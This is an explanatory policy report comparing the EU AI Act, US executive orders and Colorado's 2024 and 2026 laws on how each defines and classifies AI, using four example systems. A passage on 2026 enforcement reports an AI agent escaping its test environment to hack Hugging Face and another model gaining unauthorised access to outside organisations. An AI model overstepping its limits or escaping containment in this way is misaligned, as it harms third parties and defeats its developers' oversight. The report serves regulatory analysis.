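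The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators, despite their narrower range, because users can ask for almost any picture. The reasoning about language explains well why GPT-6 Astra can do so many things, but it explains poorly why transcription should pass the test, since writing down someone else's words requires much less than composing an answer. The reasoning could also leave out a general-purpose model for controlling robots if its only outputs were movements, and the override would then have to bring that model in.

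Like the guidelines on "AI system", these are not binding. They probably carry more weight, though, because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and has committed itself to using its own interpretation, whereas national authorities share the enforcement of the rules on AI systems. If a model fails the test and is plainly not general, the Commission is unlikely to act against its developer, although a court could still decide that the model is general-purpose.

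### Systemic risk

The second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, has a firmer legal basis because it is in Article 51 of the Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It classifies such a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP if trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, the same number that brings a one-billion-parameter model to 10²³.

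Developers count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, they count only the compute that directly adjusts the model's parameters. For the upper one, they count nearly everything that adds to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data (training examples written by another model), even if they later discard some of it. They can leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and the compute that trained a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A distilled model may therefore have much of a frontier model's ability but a far lower official compute count.

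The Commission can deal with such cases by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

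A company can contest either route, but the procedures differ. A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins. With the notification, the company can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because its test scores are well below those of the leading models. The company must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

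The Commission won't accept the argument that a model is safe because the company has added safeguards. That seems right, because building and maintaining safeguards is one of the duties that come with the classification. If safeguards exempted a model, a company could leave the regime as soon as it had built them, and nobody would check whether they still worked.

A company whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and the request must give new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

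The larger problem with this tier is that it is meant for the "most advanced" models, but its threshold stays fixed at 10²⁵ as models advance. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is much more concerned about AI risk than about regulatory burden, also supported a revision.

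The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports from an internal note that a review of the threshold was a priority for 2026, while work on the criteria for systemic risk was to be postponed. That is a pity, since better criteria would help more than a higher threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, includes a proposal to combine scores from many benchmarks into a simple measure of capability, which could rise as the leading models improve.

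### What the four systems have to do

| System | Estimated training compute | Output | General-purpose model? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis score | Around 10¹¹ FLOP | A score | No | No |
| Mammogram network | Around 10²⁰ FLOP | Risk assessments and marks on X-rays | No | No |
| Google's 2024 flood model | Under 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | River flow | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Text, including code | Yes | Presumed |

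The mammogram network, the largest of the three narrow tools, used about a thousandth of the training compute set as the lower threshold. GPT-6 Astra used around 60 times the upper threshold, so it would stay in the top tier even if that estimate were ten times too high. With more compute, the narrow tools would still fail the output and generality tests, although a mammogram network that wrote its own reports would generate text and so no longer fail the output test.

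OpenAI therefore has two sets of duties for GPT-6 Astra. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, it must keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

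The additional duties for systemic risk apply to open-source models too. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, AI that escapes human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear materials. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, or by using another method and explaining why it is adequate.

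A hospital software company that adapts GPT-6 Astra to read medical notes would not normally take over these duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-6 Astra, that is roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than a hospital project would need. The finished product could still be a high-risk AI system because of its medical use.

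### Enforcement in 2026

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, but GPT-6 Astra was released later and does not get this extra time. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not the Chapter V duties. For now, the Act therefore places heavier enforceable duties on OpenAI's model than on the mammogram network. The use-based rules alone would place the heavier duties on the mammogram network.

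The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand information, test a model, require changes, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to hold technical discussions with companies first and keep these powers in reserve. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

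Two incidents from the summer have since tested the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

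The office has limited means to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including how much compute they used. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

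Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. The definition in Article 3(63) exempts models used for research and prototyping, so a developer could claim the exemption for a model that was still in development and not yet on the market. The Commission's guidelines support a wider reading, in which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout. They also count "cyberattacks" among the serious incidents that companies must report, but don't make clear whether that includes attacks by a model on somebody else's computers.

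## US executive orders, from one broad definition to a secret cyber test

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Presidents have made most federal AI policy through executive orders, which instruct agencies to use powers Congress has already given them. The next president can revoke an order on the first day in office, so the categories in these orders tend to be short-lived. The definition of AI they use has lasted longer because it comes from a statute.

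### The definition Congress wrote

Congress defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The copy on the legal database Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, includes a second sentence, which says that AI systems take in information from machines and people, turn it into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

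Congress followed the OECD's wording of 2019, while EU legislators followed a revision from 2023, by which time chatbots were popular.

| | US statute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same three and content, as examples |
| How the system works | Automated analysis turns information into models | The system infers how to generate outputs |
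| Autonomy | Not mentioned | "varying levels of autonomy" |

The US definition has a closed list of outputs that leaves out content, so a chatbot's text fits it less clearly than a flood forecast does. GPT-6 Astra fits the definition more easily when it operates a computer, because choosing which command to run is a decision and the computer is a virtual environment. Read literally, the definition could therefore cover the model when it books a flight but not when it writes a birthday message.

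It is less clear how much ordinary software the definition excludes. The spreadsheet that forecasts sales by adding 3% makes a prediction for an objective that a person set. But a person chose the 3%, so no automated analysis produced a model. The statute's grammar allows two readings. The spreadsheet isn't AI if automated analysis is a requirement, but it is if the statute mentions such analysis only to describe how AI systems usually work.

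Epic's first sepsis model is easier to classify as AI under the US definition than under the EU's, because nothing in the US wording suggests an exemption for regression. The model takes in measurements from machines and entries from staff, its weights came from automated analysis of past records, and it outputs a prediction.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), in October. It used the statutory definition for its general instructions to agencies and added several terms. An "AI system" was any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI", so a hospital's whole record system would count if it included the sepsis score. An "AI model" could use "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques", which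 clearly includes regression.

The order defined "generative AI" separately as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic text, images, audio or video. The drafters needed the term for the provisions on labelling synthetic content, but it also covered outputs missing from the statute's list. The definition of "crime forecasting" did not depend on the technology used. It included forecasts that people make from historical crime statistics "without machines", presumably because a bad forecast can misdirect police however it is made.

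The main duties for AI developers depended on a much narrower term, "dual-use foundation model". (Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications.) A model had to meet all five parts of the definition.

| Part of the definition | The three narrow tools | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | No, each learned from one kind of record | Yes |
| Generally uses self-supervision | No, they learned from known outcomes or labels | Yes |
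| Has at least tens of billions of parameters | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly |
| Applies across a wide range of contexts | No | Yes |
| Performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or could easily be modified to do so | No | Yes |

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws to support powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards. The European Commission later took the same position on systemic risk.

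The rule of thumb for training compute shows why GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly pass the size test. If the model had only 10 billion parameters, reaching 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take

6 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁰) = 10¹⁶ tokens,

which is a thousand times the 10 trillion that OpenAI gives as a minimum for its training text. The size test was the weakest part of the definition, though, because a distilled model with 5 billion parameters would have fallen outside it however dangerous the model was.

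A developer can't easily know before training whether a model will be good at helping people make weapons. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train;
- any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train, if its training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA or proteins;
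- any computing cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order counted both whole-number and floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't stay under a threshold by changing the number format. The cluster figure is fairly consistent with the general threshold, since a cluster of that size would need 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and about five weeks at a third of full speed.

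Developers had to report their training plans, security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. They did not need permission to train or release a model. The mammogram network used around 10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of the general threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP came out the following month, so as far as outsiders know, no released model crossed the general threshold while the order was in force. The reporting duties also covered training that was under way or planned, so they may still have applied to a few companies.

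### The orders of 2025

Executive Order 14179, signed three days after the revocation, also uses the statutory definition. It directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under the Biden order that conflicted with a policy of "global AI dominance", and it called for an action plan within 180 days. Because it places no duties on companies, its broad scope does little harm, though the definition fits parts of the order awkwardly. For example, the order's stated purpose includes developing AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which is a meaningful aim for a chatbot but hardly for a river forecasting tool.

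The orders of July 2025 distinguished more carefully between kinds of AI. One speeds up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. That much power can run tens of thousands of high-end chips, while Google trained its 2024 flood model on one. Another prevents the government from using AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That order's purchasing rule applies to large language models, so it leaves out sepsis scores and flood forecasts. A third, on exports, refers to "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and separately lists applications for particular fields, such as healthcare and agriculture.

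The December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, drops these distinctions. It targets state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Under the order, the Commerce Department draws up a list of such laws, and the government considers using federal funding to press states not to enforce them, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

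The order targets state laws based on what they require. At a minimum, the Commerce Department must identify laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. The first category fits laws on decision tools, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the order cites as an example. The second could also apply to laws on frontier models, which rely heavily on published safety plans and incident reports.

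The order doesn't define AI or "state AI law", or distinguish decision tools from frontier models. Commerce could therefore list a rule about correcting sepsis scores next to a rule about publishing safety plans for models like GPT-6 Astra. The order also asks for draft federal legislation to override state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. None of those exceptions depends on whether the software is narrow or general.

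"Truthful" is also a strange standard for a prediction. A hospital can compare risk scores with what happened to its patients. If the scores consistently underestimate the risk for one group, correcting them makes them more accurate. A state law that required this correction would change the model's outputs without making them less truthful. The complaint would better fit a law that required equal scores for groups with different real risks.

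The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that, following the order, the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit against the Colorado law. xAI, which develops the frontier model Grok, brought the suit, although the law concerned automated decisions about individuals.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, or Executive Order 14409, dates from 2 June 2026. It contains no definition of AI at all. Its one special category is the "covered frontier model", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the order doesn't define that either. The order sets up a procedure for deciding which models belong in the category:

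1. A group of agencies led by the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security develops classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
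4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of improving the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners. News reports often describe them as a review before public release, which could come later.

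The order treats covered models as both useful and dangerous. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A small hospital could use a covered model to find flaws in its network while also running a sepsis score that the order does not cover.

### The bar on licensing

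The frontier-model provisions end with a rule that nothing in them authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* interprets this as forbidding the "FDA for AI" that some officials had talked about. (The Food and Drug Administration is the US regulator for medicines and medical devices. Software that reads mammograms generally needs its clearance before sale, so one of the narrow tools already faces the kind of approval that the order disclaims for frontier models.)

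That interpretation goes too far. The section itself grants no licensing power, but officials can still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. News that officials had approved a broad launch came on 8 July.

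The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly says in Gao's report that a company can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a settled licensing system, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer that watched the government take a rival's product off the market would be unwise to treat the review as optional. If companies can't safely ignore the review, the secrecy of its threshold matters more.

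### What the government has published

A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, but the administration would not describe its contents, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. Officials presented it to technology companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish it, and the order doesn't require publication.

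Even the companies at the presentation could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely on memory. The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Five Democratic senators asked for the assessment criteria. A coalition from the left and the right later called for publication, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

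Officials told the companies that the voluntary tests would not, for now, cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to Gao. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. It does not appear in the order itself and is hard to justify on grounds of cyber risk. On the day of release, an open model is as useful to an attacker as a closed model with the same hacking ability. The developer of a closed model can later restrict access to it, but downloaded copies of an open model can't be recalled. A better argument for the exemption is that open models help defenders and small companies, and that delaying their release for testing could leave the market to a few large developers.

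On 29 September, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" still stands. If agencies use the new term for everything that definition covers, they will apply it even to a federal flood forecast based on a small neural network.

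### The four systems under each order

| Order | What it covers | Three narrow tools | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14110, general instructions | AI as the statute defines it | Covered | Covered, at least when it makes decisions or recommendations |
| 14110, reporting duties | Dual-use foundation models, with interim compute thresholds | Not covered | Would have been covered |
| 14179 | AI as the statute defines it | Covered | Covered, at least when it makes decisions or recommendations |
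| December 2025 order | State AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome | Affected if a state regulates them | Affected if a state regulates it |
| 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Not covered | Very probably covered |

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench makes it a strong candidate for the cyber category. But the order doesn't require anyone to announce a decision, and a public test can't reveal the classified threshold.

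### A capability test against a compute threshold

The cyber test excludes the three narrow tools because none of them can attack a computer. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes them, by a factor of at least a million. But a company that trained a weather model at frontier scale might have had to report it under Executive Order 14110, whose interim threshold, read literally, covered "any model" above 10²⁶ operations. A cyber test would exclude that model regardless of its size.

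A capability test also works better than a compute threshold for distilled models, because their low official compute would not lower their scores on a hacking test. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* classes both "frontier AI" and compute thresholds as proxy terms. A hacking score is also a proxy, but a closer one.

The capability test is probably the better one for cyberattacks, but it is much worse for every other danger. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it gave excellent help with biological weapons or was unusually good at deceiving its overseers. Executive Order 14110 named both of those dangers. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift since then, from the safety of AI towards security against outside threats. Compute doesn't measure any of these dangers directly, but a compute threshold covers large models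 without requiring officials to choose one danger in advance.

A compute threshold is easier to plan around than Executive Order 14409, under which a company has to train a model before it can ask the government whether the model is covered. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules. Stan adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, which gives large companies an advantage.

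There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and detailed cyber tests might reveal weaknesses that the government knows about. These reasons don't justify hiding everything else. Without revealing any questions, the NSA could publish the kinds of ability it looks for, how a company can contest a decision, and how many models it has assessed.

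The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would let experts check the test without making it public, though this would take some time and money. It would still keep the threshold secret from companies that have to plan around it, and it would not address developers that never ask for a review.

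## Colorado's move from "AI systems" to decisions about people

Colorado has passed two laws to address the risk that software may treat some groups unfairly when employers, lenders and landlords use it to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The first, passed in 2024, was about "artificial intelligence systems". In 2026, before that law had taken effect, legislators replaced it with one about "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which means computation on personal data whose output people use in decisions about individuals. Neither law was aimed at frontier models, but a frontier developer sued to stop the 2024 law.

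### The 2024 act

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* in May 2024. Mekelburg (2026), in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, called it the first state law of its kind.

Colorado's definition of an AI system is close to the EU's. It also requires that a system infer how to generate its outputs, but it doesn't mention autonomy or adaptiveness. All four test systems meet the definition, probably including Epic's first sepsis score, because Colorado had no official guidelines that cast doubt on whether regression counts.

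Only one duty followed from the scope definition alone. Companies had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless it was obvious. The heavier duties applied to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on three linked definitions:

- A high-risk system makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one.
- A consequential decision has a significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms. The areas are education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.
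- A substantial factor is an AI output that assists the decision and could alter its outcome. This includes any AI-generated content or prediction about a person that somebody uses as a basis for the decision.

Developers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that used them ("deployers"), had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. Most deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system every year. When a decision went against someone, the deployer had to explain it and offer an appeal.

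### Did the 2024 act cover ordinary software?

xAI, the developer of Grok, called the act's coverage "near boundless" in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Legislators had tried to prevent this objection by excluding 18 technologies, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets, video games and chatbots with a policy against harmful content.

The list had no effect because it excluded each technology "unless" somebody used it to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one. A spreadsheet, for example, was high-risk only if somebody used it in one of these ways, and that use also removed the exclusion.

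Even so, the 2024 act covered little ordinary software, because a substantial factor had to come from an AI system, and an AI system had to infer. For example, a landlord might use a spreadsheet or a calculator to divide the rent by each applicant's income, then reject everyone above a fixed ratio. The act did not apply to either tool, because the landlord chose the rule and the tool inferred nothing.

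xAI gives some harder examples. One is a judge who has an AI system make a table of job applicants' names, law schools and grades. The table is "content" that the judge uses as a basis for hiring, even though compiling it introduces no bias. But the act also exempted systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", without any "unless" clause, and copying grades into a table looks like such a task. xAI doesn't mention this exemption when it gives the example.

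Using Grok to write interview questions is another doubtful example, because the content had to concern a particular person, and a standard set of questions for every applicant doesn't.

The act probably did cover xAI's third example, summaries of applicants' writing samples. xAI argues that AI "plays no direct role in the ultimate decision" there. This is hard to accept if an employer reads the summary instead of the sample, since a bad summary could then keep the applicant from getting the job.

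The 2024 definition was broad within the eight areas, where almost any AI output about a person could count, but it did not cover most everyday software. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, proposed limiting the definition to systems designed or substantially modified "with the intended purpose of making" a consequential decision. This would have excluded most uses of general-purpose models. It would also have excluded software that ranks job applicants for a manager to choose from, because that software is intended only to assist the manager's decision. The proposal seems too narrow for a law about unfair hiring.

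### Why a frontier developer sued

Polis signed the act "with reservations". In August 2025 Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic". That month legislators postponed its effective date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 without changing its substance. xAI sued over it on 9 April 2026.

According to xAI, Grok is high-risk because recruiters use it to screen résumés, mortgage brokers use it in underwriting, and health-care providers use it to help review medical images. This is a fair reading of the act, which covered Grok because of how customers used it, regardless of its training compute or most dangerous abilities. xAI also points out that the act did not regulate outputs about protein folding or computer code, but imposed duties once somebody used the same model on job applications. xAI argues that this makes the act unconstitutional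 because it singles out certain subjects of speech.

xAI's main objection concerns free speech. It argues that choosing training data and adjusting a model's behaviour are forms of expression, and that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to redesign or retrain Grok. This is the real connection between a hiring law and frontier development. If one model serves every customer, a duty that arises from hiring could change the answers that everyone else gets.

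The connection is weaker than xAI suggests, though. The developer's duty covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI also lists changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every query, as one way to reduce bias. It could do that for a hiring product alone without changing the underlying model.

The complaint also cites national security and the need for American dominance in AI as reasons the act's burden on interstate commerce was excessive. These are mostly reasons to let companies develop frontier models. They count against a rule on résumé screening only if the rule would slow that development, so the argument depends on xAI's claim about retraining.

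xAI's other claims are that the act regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and was itself discriminatory, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted systems used only to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) intervened on this last ground on 24 April. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some deliberate ones. The exemption was a real legal weakness. The other half of the objection is less convincing, because the definition covered only "unlawful" differences, and a gap between groups that no other law prohibits probably wouldn't count. The Department described the act as a law about products for mortgage lending, student admissions and choosing job candidates. Its statement objected to the state's rules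 for those products, and made no complaint about rules for dangerous model capabilities.

### A suspension that covers both laws

On 27 April the court suspended enforcement at the parties' request. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the order applies to the 2024 act and to any replacement passed in the same legislative session. It works as follows:

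1. The state adopts final rules to implement the law.
2. xAI then has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues.
3. The court rules on the request.
4. The attorney general can act only on violations that happen more than 14 days after that ruling.

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce it for some time after that. The order's wording is not limited to violations by xAI. By mid-November, xAI had not filed its request.

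### ADMT, piece by piece

The 2026 definition doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence". A technology is ADMT if it meets three conditions:

- It processes personal data.
- It uses computation to generate an output, such as a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation.
- Somebody uses the output to make, guide or assist a decision or judgment about an individual.

The new definition doesn't require software to infer or learn, so in this respect it is broader than the old one. A tenant-screening program that applied the landlord's rent-to-income rule would be ADMT, although it was never an AI system under the 2024 act. The broader scope makes sense, because a rejected tenant is no better off if the landlord made up the rule than if a computer learned it from data. The definition also avoids the EU's argument over regression, since both versions of Epic's sepsis score are plainly ADMT.

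Most of the duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which somebody uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A machine-based system that infers | Any computation on personal data that informs a decision about an individual |
| Influence on the decision | Assists it and could alter the outcome | Is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
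| Areas of life | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Calculators, databases and so on | Excluded only if they were not high-risk anyway | Excluded outright |
| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management, yearly assessments, notices and appeals | Documentation, notices, correction of data and human review |

Although the wording changed from "could alter" to "affects", the law probably still covers an employer that relies on a score but has a person make the final choice, because the act lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome. A strict reading of "affects" would make the law much narrower, because a rejected applicant would have to show that the employer would have decided differently without the score, which is nearly impossible to prove. The attorney general may settle the question with rules that set presumptions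 and give examples.

A consequential decision must relate to one of seven "covered domains": education, employment, buying or renting a home in Colorado, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The decision can be about whether a person gets something, or about the terms if they are bad enough to limit access. Routine scheduling, advertising, internet search and content moderation don't count.

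The act also excludes fraud prevention, which could leave real harms uncovered. If a bank refuses a loan because its software wrongly flagged the applicant as a fraudster, the bank could argue that the act gives the applicant no right to an explanation. The 2024 act excluded anti-fraud software only when it played no substantial part in such decisions.

### Calculators, spreadsheets and chatbots

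The Colorado General Assembly excluded 14 technologies from the definition of ADMT, this time without an "unless" clause. It excluded calculators and databases, but it excluded spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. The act doesn't define machine learning, so the argument over regression could return on a small scale. For example, if a bank fits a regression elsewhere and puts the weights in a spreadsheet to score loan applicants, it is unclear whether the spreadsheet "uses machine learning".

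Colorado also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review in administrative processing. This exclusion should cover the judge's table of grades.

A chatbot is outside the definition if nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision and it has an acceptable-use policy that prohibits using its output in one. Grok can serve as a test because xAI sets out its terms of service in the complaint. The consumer terms prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, jobs, housing, medical care and similar matters. That is close to what the act requires, but xAI might have to widen the ban to cover decisions that a person makes with Grok's help. The business version seems unlikely to qualify for this exclusion, because its terms contain no such express ban and xAI reports that business customers already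 use Grok to assist with important decisions.

A company can't exempt its decisions from the law by using a chatbot whose terms forbid that use. A landlord who pastes rental applications into a consumer chatbot and asks for a ranking intends to use it in a consequential decision, so the exclusion doesn't apply and the landlord has a deployer's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have no duties, because developers must provide documentation only if they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for such decisions. Legislators thus adopted something like BSA's test of intended purpose to limit developers' duties, but left deployers covered.

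### Lighter duties

The weaker duties probably help companies more than the new definition does. The law drops the duty of reasonable care against discrimination, along with the required risk-management programmes and yearly assessments. Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses, training data and limitations. Deployers must notify people that they use covered ADMT. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". Existing discrimination law still applies to developers and deployers, and courts will divide responsibility between them according to fault.

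The new act omits the two main targets of xAI's suit, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for promoting diversity. xAI could still argue that compulsory documentation is compelled speech. It has had little success so far with a related argument against a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A federal court refused to block that law in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026).

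### The four systems under both acts

| System | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis scores | AI systems, and arguably high-risk | ADMT, but most Colorado hospitals are exempt |
| Mammogram network | AI system, exempt once cleared by a federal agency | ADMT, exempt as a federally overseen medical device |
| Google's flood model | AI system, but not high-risk | Not ADMT |
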